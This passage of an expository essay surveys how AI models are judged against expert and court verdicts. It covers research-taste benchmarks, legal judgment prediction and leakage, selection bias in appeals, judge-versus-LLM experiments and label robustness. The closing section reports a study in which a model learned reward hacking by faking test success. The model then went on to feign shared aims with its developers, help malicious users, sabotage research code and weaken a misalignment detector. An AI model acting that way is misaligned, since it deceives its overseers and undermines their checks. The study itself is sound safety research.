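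Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the final labels 77% of the time, but that estimate combines scores from people who may not have rated both proposals. On the 50 pairs that another person had rated in full, they report 83% agreement. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and the other models did no better than chance. Fable 5's agreement rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest.

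The models made some systematic mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed their stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the prompt, although their instructions, like the experts', told them not to focus on this. Removing the prompt improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same prompt, but that improvement amounts to only about three pairs. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. Showing models examples of the experts' choices helped some models but not others, and the models often used the examples to work out which techniques particular researchers liked.

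Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score of any model was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% could be due to chance, or it could mean that the model's choices consistently favor something the experts don't value, such as a close fit to the prompt.

A low score doesn't prove that a model's judgement is worse than an expert's, because the labels are ten people's preferences and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The experts also had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

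Models do much better when a test measures results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding model, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computation and at about a thirtieth of the cost. It could learn from each experiment before choosing the next, whereas a model taking TASTE has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it.

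Peer review offers a larger supply of expert verdicts. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine learning conference and labelled them with the reviewers' soundness scores. The reviewers had the full papers, including the results, while a model must predict soundness from the proposal alone.

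## What does a model learn from the outcomes of court cases and appeals?

Courts and appeal bodies have produced far more expert verdicts than any research team could commission. But published decisions often contain the answer a model is supposed to predict, and most disputes never reach a reviewer.

### Law as a prediction

In an 1897 essay, Holmes imagined a "bad man" who doesn't care about right and wrong but wants to stay out of trouble with the state. This man needs to know only what the courts will do to him. Holmes concluded that "law" means only "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact." Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, points out that on this view the law has no meaning where nobody can predict the courts.

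H. L. A. Hart objected that Holmes described the law only from the outside. People within a legal system also use its rules as reasons for what they do. This matters most for judges. A lawyer can try to predict a judge's ruling, but the judge can't decide the case that way, because she hasn't made the ruling yet. Even a colleague's reliable prediction would give her no reason to rule as predicted.

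Eliot (2020), in *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning*, quotes a fanciful example. A lawyer's investigators find that a judge favours the plaintiff 84% of the time after breakfast at McDonald's, and the defendant 90% of the time after breakfast at Dunkin' Donuts. One morning the judge eats at McDonald's, and the lawyer argues in court that the judge must therefore find for the plaintiff. The figures might help a client decide whether to settle that day, but it is absurd to use them as a legal argument.

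A model that only forecasts rulings can use anything that improves the forecast, including facts that could not justify a ruling, such as what the judge ate for breakfast. Accurate forecasts are therefore little evidence that a model relies only on considerations that could justify the decision, as a model that decides cases should.

Letting a forecaster decide cases could also stop the law from changing, because its rulings would repeat past patterns and then become training data for the next model. Stiglitz worries that forecasts could have a similar effect even if judges ignore them. People may drop claims that would lose under current law, but courts need some of those cases to change the law.

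### What a forecaster may see

A forecasting model learns from the documents of past cases, each paired with its outcome. If x is everything known before the decision and Y is the outcome, the model estimates P(Y | x). The difficulty is keeping later information out of x.

Stiglitz's model of the US Supreme Court uses the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of the hearing. It leaves out the date of the ruling, because a divided court may take longer to decide. Stiglitz trained it on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024 term. Some earlier researchers had split cases at random between training and testing. A model could then learn how the court tended to rule in a given term from some of its cases and apply that to the rest, which a real forecaster couldn't do.

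Researchers have tried to predict the US Supreme Court's decisions since at least 1957, and in the 1960s they entered the facts of each case on punched cards. For the term that began in 2002, Ruger and colleagues ran a contest between legal experts and an algorithm that used only six facts about each case, such as the area of law and the court it came from. The algorithm predicted 75% of the cases correctly, compared with 59% for the experts. Katz and colleagues (2017) later tested a model on nearly two centuries of decisions. It correctly predicted 70.2% of case outcomes and 71.9% of individual justices' votes.

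Researchers have also tried to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. *DRAssist* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 75% for an early model that used short sequences of words. But the words came from the court's judgments, which judges write after they have decided the case.

### Answers hidden in the input

Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) reports that only 12 of them did so. In many of the others, the model used the text of the final judgment, including the verdict, a problem researchers call leakage. The few models that did predict decisions were much less accurate. Even a judgment's summary of the facts may favour the winning side, because the judgment is written to justify the decision.

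Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured leakage in 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals, such as claims for unfair dismissal. Their models were given a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the judgment with instructions to omit the outcome. Human experts still found hints of the outcome in about a quarter of the test claims.

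The best model was a simple classifier that looked for 5,000 three-word phrases. A language model flagged 200 of these, such as "claimant failed to", as giving away the outcome, and the researchers tested the classifier with and without them.

| Phrases available to the classifier | Average F1 across wins, losses and other outcomes |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 flagged phrases | 56.1 |
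| All in training, but no flagged phrases in testing | 60.9 |
| No flagged phrases in training | 61.6 |

The giveaways alone were enough to achieve most of the classifier's score and to outscore two employment law specialists, who got about 51 with the same summaries. But the classifier did almost as well when it was trained without them. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments can still be useful training data if researchers check them for leakage.

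That conclusion depends on how well the language model identified the giveaways. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor agreed with its classifications only 53% of the time. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is presumably part of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a type of claim known from the day the worker files it. The other 4,800 phrases may also hint at the outcome in subtler ways, because the judge chose which facts to mention. The score of 61.6 may therefore still overstate how well the classifier would predict a pending case.

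The safest way to avoid leakage is to use documents written before the decision. Medvedeva and colleagues (2021) did this for the European Court of Human Rights, and performance fell. Watson and colleagues note that removing leakage may not explain the whole drop, since such documents can also lack facts that the court considered later.

### Cases decided after the training data ended

Large language models add another source of leakage, because their training data may include material about a case. Removing the judgment from the prompt doesn't solve this. For a similar reason, the National Law Review published AI forecasts of *Chatrie*, a Supreme Court case, while the case was still pending. After the ruling, nobody could have been sure that a forecast hadn't drawn on the decision or on commentary about it.

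A test on medical trials suggests how much this can matter. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) had four models predict which late-stage cancer trials would stop early. Each model's score is the probability that it ranks a trial that stopped early as riskier than one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on the main test set but 0.65 on trials settled after its training data ended. The other three models also did worse on these later trials. Memory may not be the only reason, because the later trials may also have been harder to predict, and a simple statistical model with no memory of the results scored only 0.57 on them.

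*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which tests models on decisions from six European legal systems, found no sign that memorization made the models more accurate on decisions they could have seen in training.

Stiglitz's forecaster avoids most of this problem. It builds on Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, before the test term began that October. The table compares its results for that term with those of the older methods, which Stiglitz retrained on more recent data.

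| Forecaster | Cases correct | Votes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "reverse" | 73% | 65% |
| Ruger and colleagues' method | 72% | 68% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, without information from after the hearing | 73% | 68% |
| Stiglitz's model | 82% | 74% |
| People on a forecasting website | 76% | 81% |

The Supreme Court mostly takes cases it suspects the lower court got wrong, so always predicting "reverse" is a strong baseline, and the older methods did no better at predicting case outcomes. Stiglitz's model beat that baseline by nine percentage points, but the court decided fewer than 60 cases that term, so the difference is about five cases. The human forecasters could read commentary and change their forecasts until shortly before a ruling. Stiglitz used other language models to extract information from the filings, which could have influenced the results if any of those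 models had learned the rulings in training.

An endorsement label is a probability, so the model's probabilities also need to be accurate. The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a vote to reverse, 0 for a vote to affirm). The model scored 0.17. A forecaster who gave every vote a 65% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.23, so the model's probabilities contain information about individual votes.

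That information may not be about the law. The model was most accurate on decisions issued in June, predicting 90% of them correctly. The court tends to release its most controversial cases that month, and Stiglitz attributes the accuracy to these cases often dividing the justices along ideological lines, which are easy for the model to learn.

*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on every case argued in the following term and found the same tendency. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes came from the justices' usual alignments, not from analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the court decided on narrow technical grounds. Knowing how individual judges tend to vote helps little when a case is decided on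 a technical point.

Models do badly at predicting who wins the hardest cases. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models from 2024 on cases that had divided the judges. The models picked the winning side only 46 to 54% of the time, and they agreed with each other more often than with the court. They saw only a five-paragraph summary of each case, and the summaries may have favoured one side. Still, agreement between several models is weak evidence that a court would agree with them.

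### Health insurance appeals

In an insurance appeal, an independent reviewer upholds or overturns an insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) presents a dataset of these appeals from three public databases in New York and California.

The summaries in those databases often reveal the outcome. One describes an infant with breathing problems whose parents want the insurer to pay for a drug, then reports that the reviewing physician found the denial should be overturned. In 1,000 summaries, Gartner marked the passages containing information that a patient could have known before appealing, then trained a small model to extract such passages from all 73,987. A second model identified descriptions too vague for an informed guess, such as "My hospital stay was denied".

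The test set contains 9,745 appeals. Reviewers upheld 5,177 of the denials (53%) and overturned 4,393 wholly or partly (45%). The other 175 appeals had descriptions that were too vague. Three small models trained on the dataset predicted the right category 71%, 73% and 74% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only instructions and two examples, was right 53% of the time, no better than answering "upheld" every time.

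The trained models probably learned which denials reviewers tend to overturn. For example, reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug, in California's state-regulated commercial plans. A model can learn this pattern without understanding the medical evidence or reading an insurance contract. It can't predict outcomes much better than such patterns allow, because it doesn't see the patient's records or the contract, both of which may affect the outcome.

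The 74% figure may be somewhat high for a real forecast. The extraction model makes some mistakes, so hints of the outcome may remain. Gartner also split the cases at random instead of by date, so the models could learn from appeals decided after the ones in the test.

Gartner's models predict whether a reviewer would overturn a denial if the patient appealed. Gartner distinguishes this from whether the denial should be overturned under the law and the contract. Gartner considers external appeals a reasonable stand-in for unbiased review, but reviewers can still make mistakes, hold biases or respond to bad financial incentives. The data give no way to correct for this, so Gartner warns users not to treat a predicted outcome as the appropriate one. Training a model to predict whether a denial should be overturned would require new labels, made under different instructions.

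Suppose reviewers wrongly uphold most denials of a new treatment. An accurate model will predict that patients are likely to lose their appeals, which may help them decide whether to get a lawyer. If an insurer used the same prediction to decide whether to pay, it would adopt the reviewers' mistake as its own policy. Gartner gives semi-automated review of appeals as an example of possible misuse of the models.

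### Only disputed cases reach a reviewer

The 45% figure doesn't mean that insurers are wrong about almost half of their denials. The dataset includes only denials that someone took to an external reviewer. Let s be the share of all denials that reach external review, and u the share of the remaining denials that reviewers would overturn if they saw them. The share of all denials that reviewers would overturn is then

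s × 0.45 + (1 − s) × u.

Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 denials, 100 of them reach external review, and reviewers overturn 45. If reviewers would also overturn 5% of the other 9,900, the total overturned would be 540, or 5.4% of all denials. If they would overturn 60% of the others, the total would be 5,985, or about 60%. The appeals data would be the same in both cases. When few patients appeal, the share of all denials that reviewers would overturn depends almost entirely on denials that no reviewer has seen.

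The rate for those unseen denials could be higher or lower than 45%. Patients with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would leave weaker cases among the rest. But Gartner notes that patients often don't appeal because they wrongly believe they can't win, and others with strong cases may lack the time or help. The insurer may also correct its most obvious mistakes in internal appeals, so those denials never reach an external reviewer. Most of the dataset's cases come from people over 50 with commercial insurance in two states.

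Even for the denials that patients did appeal, 45% isn't an error rate, because it includes partial overturns and reviewers may see information that the insurer didn't have. Reviewers can also wrongly overturn a denial or wrongly uphold one.

The best-known theory of this problem comes from lawsuits. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the two sides usually settle when one of them is very likely to win. A simple model shows why. Let p be the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning, d the defendant's estimate of the same chance, J the amount at stake and C the combined cost of a trial. If both sides care only about the money, some settlement is better for both of them unless

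(p − d) × J > C.

If $100,000 is at stake and a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 in total, going to trial makes sense only if the plaintiff puts the chance of a plaintiff win more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. In a clear case, the two sides will probably make similar estimates and settle. The cases that reach court are therefore disproportionately ones on which informed people can disagree.

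Priest and Klein also predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials under certain conditions, such as when both sides have the same amount at stake. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, find that most other models of litigation give little support to the 50% prediction. The more basic point, that litigated disputes are not a random sample of all disputes, holds in nearly all the models, and a large body of evidence supports it.

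A 50% win rate doesn't prove that the individual cases were close. As Stiglitz points out, half could have been certain wins and the other half certain losses. Stiglitz's forecasts put most Supreme Court cases at slightly more than a 50% chance of reversal, with few certain losers. But the justices choose most of the cases they hear, so this pattern may reflect their choices as well as the parties' decisions to settle.

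A model trained on appeals learns only from decisions that someone chose to appeal. Gartner's models estimate P(overturned | x, the patient appealed), so an insurer that applied them to every denial would be using them on cases unlike those in the training data. The dataset also contains no wrongful approvals, because patients don't appeal when an insurer agrees to pay. Similarly, a social network's content filter trained only on appeals against removed posts would learn about posts that moderators wrongly removed but not about posts that they wrongly left up.

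### When the reviewer rejects only the reason

A record of who won can also leave out what the reviewer objected to. The US Patent Trial and Appeal Board hears appeals from people whose patent applications an examiner has rejected. In *PILOT-Bench*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 of these appeals. They had a language model separate the applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings from the Board's opinion, then asked other models to predict the outcome without seeing the opinion.

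The best model, OpenAI's o3, was right 58 to 61% of the time, depending on the setup. Another, Solar-pro2, reached about 54%, and its pattern of scores was close to what it would get by always giving the most common outcome. Reading both sides' arguments therefore seems to have improved o3's accuracy by only about six points over always giving that outcome. Unlike the small insurance models, these models had no special training on the reviewer's past decisions, so the Board may be more predictable than this suggests. It could also be less predictable, because the arguments came from the Board's own account of them and nobody checked by hand that the opinions had been fully removed.

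The Board's outcomes are more detailed than "upheld" and "overturned". It can reverse an examiner's rejection and add its own new ground of rejection. The applicant has then won the appeal but still has no patent. If a dataset recorded this only as "reversed", a model could learn that the application was acceptable, when the Board had disagreed only with the examiner's reason for rejecting it.

Forecasting is more useful when a model looks for a specific fault that would by itself justify sending a decision back. Kapoor and colleagues describe a simple system at the US Social Security Administration that checks benefits decisions for such faults. For example, it flags a denial that doesn't address one of the applicant's medical claims. The system can find this omission using only the application and the text of the decision, and an official can correct it before the applicant appeals.

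## If judges depart from the written law, which should a model follow?

A model trained on past rulings learns what judges did, which may not be what the law required. Court records seldom show how often the two differ, because real cases vary in many ways at once. Researchers have therefore given judges different versions of the same simulated case, changing only a few details, and later given the same files to language models. The models mostly followed the written law more closely than the judges did. The judges' rulings are poor training labels if they were mistakes, but if the judges were using good judgement, a model that sticks to the written law lacks some of that judgement.

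In law, formalism means deciding a case by the legal rule alone. Realists hold that judges also respond to sympathy, morality and the consequences of a ruling, and some think they should.

### A general's appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting them. The appeal depended on whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes. The judges had 55 minutes with the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and an earlier appeal decision.

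The researchers varied the earlier decision and the description of the general. The decision either required specific direction, which favoured the general, or did not, which supported the conviction. In both versions, it was a weak precedent that judges could lawfully reject. The general was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers considered his character legally irrelevant.

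In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) then ran it 100 times with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report.

| General | Earlier decision favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
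|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remorseful | Conviction | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Remorseful | Reversal | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unrepentant | Conviction | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unrepentant | Reversal | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Overall, the judges upheld the unrepentant general's conviction 93% of the time and the remorseful general's 56% of the time. The precedent had no detectable effect on them. The students and GPT-4o followed the precedent and showed no significant sympathy for the remorseful general. Law professors had predicted that precedent would influence the judges more than the general's character would, so even experts may be wrong about how a reviewer decides.

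The evidence that sympathy swayed the judges is weaker than it looks from the overall figures. Only about eight judges considered each version, and most of the gap comes from the 40% in the top row. When the precedent favoured reversal, the judges treated the two generals almost alike. They were also more likely to uphold the remorseful general's conviction when the precedent favoured him, which neither formalism nor realism would predict. Posner and Saran suspect this is due to the small sample.

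There is better evidence that precedent has a weak influence. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) reports a follow-up with 299 judges from seven countries. Precedent had a barely detectable effect, estimated to be smaller than that of legally irrelevant facts about the defendant.

In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent, the statute and sometimes policy, but none of them mentioned sympathy. A model trained on those reasons would learn a formalist explanation that doesn't fit the votes. Training it on the votes instead might teach it to favour remorseful defendants without teaching it whether that is right.

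Judges also sometimes vote by mistake. Three judges voted to reverse the conviction although the reasons they gave supported upholding it, and Spamann and Klöhn corrected the data. A dataset of only the original votes would have had the wrong decision for almost 10% of the judges.

### Asking a model to decide like a judge

Posner and Saran tried six ways of getting GPT-4o to decide as the judges had. When asked to predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 18 for three versions of the case and 17 for the fourth. When told that real judges consider sympathy, it often acknowledged the general's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant to his guilt. It also stopped following precedent, which brought its average results slightly closer to the judges', but for the wrong reason.

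GPT-4o could describe other ways of judging without adopting them. The researchers gave it Lon Fuller's *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, in which five fictional judges with different philosophies consider whether trapped cavers who ate a companion are guilty of murder. It predicted that two of these judges would uphold the remorseful general's conviction, two would reverse it and one would not decide. But when told to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When judging as a realist, it gave moral and practical reasons for the result that the precedent supported.

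Telling GPT-4o that it was a subject in a social science experiment made little difference. Sympathy had a measurable effect only when the researchers asked GPT-4o, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right. Posner and Saran say that this brought it closer to the judges, but they also report that it was more likely to endorse the sympathetic general's conviction, which is the opposite of sympathy's effect on the judges.

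They also repeated the original experiment 14 times with other models or settings. In 12 of these runs, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', but could still differ greatly from the students'. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by 33 percentage points on average and from the judges' by about 60. Some models that could read the full documents did respond to sympathy, but in one run the effect was reversed.

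One possible explanation is that models learn from textbooks and published opinions, which present judges as following the law. Posner and Saran also suggest that developers may have trained the models to respect the rule of law. However, Posner and Saran changed only the models' instructions and didn't train a model on the judges' votes, so their experiment doesn't show that a model couldn't learn to imitate the judges.

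### Rules and standards

Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, used an ordinary car accident case to test whether judges follow the law more closely when it is a rule or when it is a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves more of that decision to the judge who later hears the case.

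Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), an economic analysis, explains the choice between rules and standards in terms of when the work is done. A rule takes more work to create because lawmakers have to investigate the problem before any case arises. A standard takes more work to use because people have to predict how a court will apply it, and the court then has to work out an answer. If a rule takes F extra hours to write and saves s hours per case, it saves time overall once there are more than F/s cases. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 extra hours to write and saves two hours per case saves time overall after 500 cases.

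Developers face a similar choice when they make labels. Berlin and Swanda's 300-line definition of harassment takes a lot of work to write, but developers can then use it to label any number of conversations. Asking a reviewer to consider each conversation takes less preparation but more work per conversation. Kaplow also notes that a standard can gradually become a rule if courts treat earlier rulings as binding. Whether this had happened to one of the standards in the car accident case affects the results.

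### The car accident

A woman was severely injured while her friend was driving. A court had already set her damages for pain and similar losses at $750,000, and the judge only had to decide which state's law applied. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The 61 federal judges had 50 minutes and were given a previous judge's findings, both sides' arguments and the full text of the legal sources cited.

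The case was before a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming had a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota had a standard, which calls for the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived at the time of the accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both people lived in the other state. The researchers also made either the injured woman or the driver more sympathetic by varying details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer.

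In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same materials and ran each of the eight versions 25 times. The table combines the versions that differ only in who was more sympathetic.

| Court | Accident in | Expected result | Judges who reached it | GPT-5 runs that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
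| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |

The judges reached the expected result 52% of the time, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached it every time. Most of the other models also beat the judges. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or GPT-5. GPT-5 couldn't identify the study the materials came from, so it is less likely to have memorised the answers.

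Klerman and Spamann describe their evidence that rules constrain judges more than standards do as weak at best. The judges reached the expected result in 77% of the Wyoming cases, which involved a rule, and 46% of the South Dakota cases, which involved a standard, but only 13 judges had a Wyoming case. Klerman and Spamann also acknowledge that the design is flawed because the two states' laws differ in content as well as form. Wyoming's law points to the place of the accident, and South Dakota's points to the place where both people lived. A judge who always preferred the law of the place of the accident would score 100% in Wyoming and 0% in South Dakota, even if the difference between rules and standards had no effect on their decisions.

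Some judges may have had that preference. In a summary that Lutzi (2023) posted on the blog *Conflict of Laws*, Klerman and Spamann write that judges in South Dakota tended to apply the law of the place of the accident, though only slightly (26 of 48 judges). A cleaner experiment would test the same content written once as a rule and once as a standard.

### Were the judges wrong?

The judges may have made mistakes, in which case a model trained on their rulings would learn to repeat them. Their written reasons partly support this. The driver had moved to another state after the accident, but for this purpose South Dakota law considers where people lived when it happened. Of the 26 judges who departed from the expected result in South Dakota, 14 overlooked this rule and argued that the two people lived in different states. Careful reviewers would presumably correct that mistake if somebody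 pointed it out. Real judges also have more time, and clerks and colleagues who might catch it.

On the other reading, the judges were trying to do justice. Of the 61 judges, 42 chose Nebraska law, which gave the injured woman full compensation. The judges chose it in 70% of the cases where the law seemed to call for it and in 68% of the cases where the law seemed to require the cap. Coin tosses would favour Nebraska 42 or more times out of 61 less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the rulings, even though their 52% score is close to what coin tosses would produce. A judge who always awarded full compensation, regardless of which law applied, would have scored 54%.

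Klerman and Spamann's 2021 draft describes this preference for full compensation as unexpected. The preference may reflect a widely shared view that caps are unfair, since 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, after the experiment, because the cap violated the right to a jury trial. A model that enforced the Kansas cap in 2018 would have followed the law as written but applied a limit that the state's highest court rejected the next year.

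However, the judges' reasons give little direct evidence that they were avoiding the cap. Both judges who ruled wrongly in the Wyoming version of the case cited a public policy exception, and none of the 17 who ruled wrongly in the South Dakota version mentioned the cap. By contrast, GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran also tested, mentioned the cap in seven of its 21 wrong rulings in that version. Some judges may have concealed their motives or been unaware of them, but others may have misread the law in a way that happened to help the injured woman.

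The expected result may also be wrong. Klerman and Spamann think that earlier rulings had in effect turned South Dakota's standard into a rule about where both people lived. Posner and Saran disagree, because the legal sources in the file allow a court to consider other connections to a state, and even which state has the better law. One judge who chose Kansas argued that the woman was treated there and the car came from a rental company there. If that view was permissible, GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota shows only that it always agreed with the researchers. An endorsement label would instead record how many judges took each view.

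A model with a fixed preference can also score perfectly under one law. GPT-4.1 always reached the expected result in South Dakota and never did in Wyoming, apparently because it applied the law of the state where both people lived, regardless of what the court's own law required. GPT-5 responded to the difference between the two courts, so its results are better evidence that it was following the law.

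Neither reading explains both experiments well. If judges generally bent the law to help people they liked, they should have done so in the car accident experiment too. A sense of justice doesn't easily explain why a general's remorse after the war would affect whether judges found that he had aided crimes during it. Posner and Saran suggest that a judge could treat remorse as evidence of the general's earlier state of mind, but no judge in the experiment gave that reason.

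In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided like the students and few people would think students make better judges. This doesn't follow, because professionals may be better at running a trial or assessing witnesses and still do worse on a single legal question under time pressure. *Silicon Formalism* leaves open whether the models' growing adherence to the law makes them better or worse.

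Success can sometimes be measured without relying on a judge's verdict. Posner and Saran discuss an experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) on New York bail decisions. State law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee, but many also considered public safety. A model that predicted the risk of flight could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. If flight is all that matters, that is a good reason not to train on the judges' decisions. A realist might reply that the judges were right to consider public safety and that the law was too narrow.

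### From theories of judging to methods of training

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that legal theory can help developers with this problem, because judges and AI models both have to apply general language and past decisions to cases nobody foresaw. Hart thought that a rule's wording settles the clear cases, but that judges have to make a fresh choice in the doubtful ones.

Hart's view suggests that judges in the car accident case usually erred when they departed from Wyoming's rule, but may have been doing their job when they made a choice under South Dakota's standard. A developer could label clear cases with the legal answer and doubtful ones with judges' verdicts, recording how often the judges disagreed. But someone first has to decide which cases are clear, and the researchers themselves disagree about South Dakota.

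Ronald Dworkin gave moral principles a larger role. In his theory, a judge first discards interpretations that don't fit past decisions, then chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares the first step to a model's initial training on large amounts of text, and the second to later training on a constitution. A principle such as "be just" still leaves the model to decide what justice requires, using whatever meaning it learned in its initial training. Caputo therefore suggests adding human decisions on concrete cases to show what each principle means, and higher principles for resolving conflicts, such as when minority rights should outweigh majority opinion.

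Cass Sunstein's theory starts with particular cases. It holds that people who disagree about morality can often agree on how to decide a case, and on a narrow reason for the decision. Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed a training method based partly on this idea. They collect cases, such as legal questions that people posted on Reddit, and ask experts which facts matter. If the experts say that a person's age matters, a language model writes versions of the case with people of different ages, and members of the public judge how an AI system should respond to each. When Caputo wrote, nobody had trained a language model this way.

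Caputo worries that letting experts choose the relevant facts excludes other people's views. Caputo suggests instead having a model generate many variations of a case from principles chosen by the public, so that people's verdicts show which differences matter. The war-crimes experiment, which also varied a few facts of one case, shows a risk in this approach. A model trained on the judges' verdicts could learn that a general's later remorse affects whether he aided the crimes, and the verdicts alone would not show whether that was a principle worth learning or a bias.

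## Does training on reviewers' judgement hold up better in new situations?

A model trained on verdicts about one general will eventually have to judge very different defendants. The main argument for endorsement labels is that they prepare a model for this, because a reviewer's verdict reflects the rule's purpose, which still applies in cases that the wording doesn't fit. Whether the argument works depends on how the new case differs from the old ones.

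### Four kinds of robustness

John's rule against shoes is simple enough to illustrate four different challenges.

| Challenge | Example | Label that should do better |
|---|---|---|
| Loopholes | A visitor exploits the wording by walking in with muddy bare feet | Endorsement |
| Unforeseen cases | A delivery robot rolls in on dirty wheels | Endorsement |
| Deliberate pressure | A visitor in boots insists that John would make an exception for her | Unclear |
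| A change of rules | John decides to allow slippers | Breach |

A model that loses reward only for breaking rules isn't penalized for tracking in mud if no rule forbids it, and models trained with reinforcement learning tend to find such gaps. An endorsement label penalizes the mud if the reviewer notices it, but it may also let the model earn reward by hiding the mud or persuading John to accept it.

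Nobody is looking for a gap in the rule in the robot case. The robot's breach label is 0 only because John never thought about wheels. John would know what to do about the robot, but the model has only his past verdicts. It will judge the robot correctly only if it has learned from them that he objects to dirt.

A visitor in boots who pushes back against a no-shoes rule can argue about little except whether boots are shoes. A model trained to weigh the whole case might be swayed by a good story. But an attacker who knows the exact wording of a literal rule can stay just outside it.

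Breach labels should be the easiest to update when the rules change, provided that labellers recorded each condition separately. If they noted what every visitor was wearing, John can remove slippers from the formula and recompute the labels immediately. With endorsement labels, he would have to judge the visitors in slippers again.

Very few experiments compare the two kinds of label on these challenges. Most compare training on examples of good behaviour with training on the principles behind it. This is only indirect evidence, because either kind of label can supply the examples, and a principle can be as literal as a rule.

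### What a rewarded loophole teaches

Developers often reward a model when its code passes a set of automatic tests. A model can sometimes meet this literal condition without solving the task, for example by making the program stop and report success before any test runs. This is a form of reward hacking, and a reviewer who read the code would reject it.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that the tests had never rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage the study's code. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, it wrote a weakened version of a tool for detecting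 misaligned models, probably to avoid being caught.

Training the model on reviewers' verdicts only partly stopped it from misbehaving. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming. So the effects of this training don't automatically carry over from one kind of work to another.

The researchers had more success when they changed the instructions the model saw during training. If the instructions described the tricks as acceptable, the model still learned to use them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The tests hadn't changed, so the harm seems to come from rewarding a model for something it has grounds to treat as forbidden. A label that records only whether the tests passed can lead to such rewards without anyone noticing. But the researchers taught the model the tricks on purpose, so the experiment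 doesn't show how often the same thing would happen by accident.

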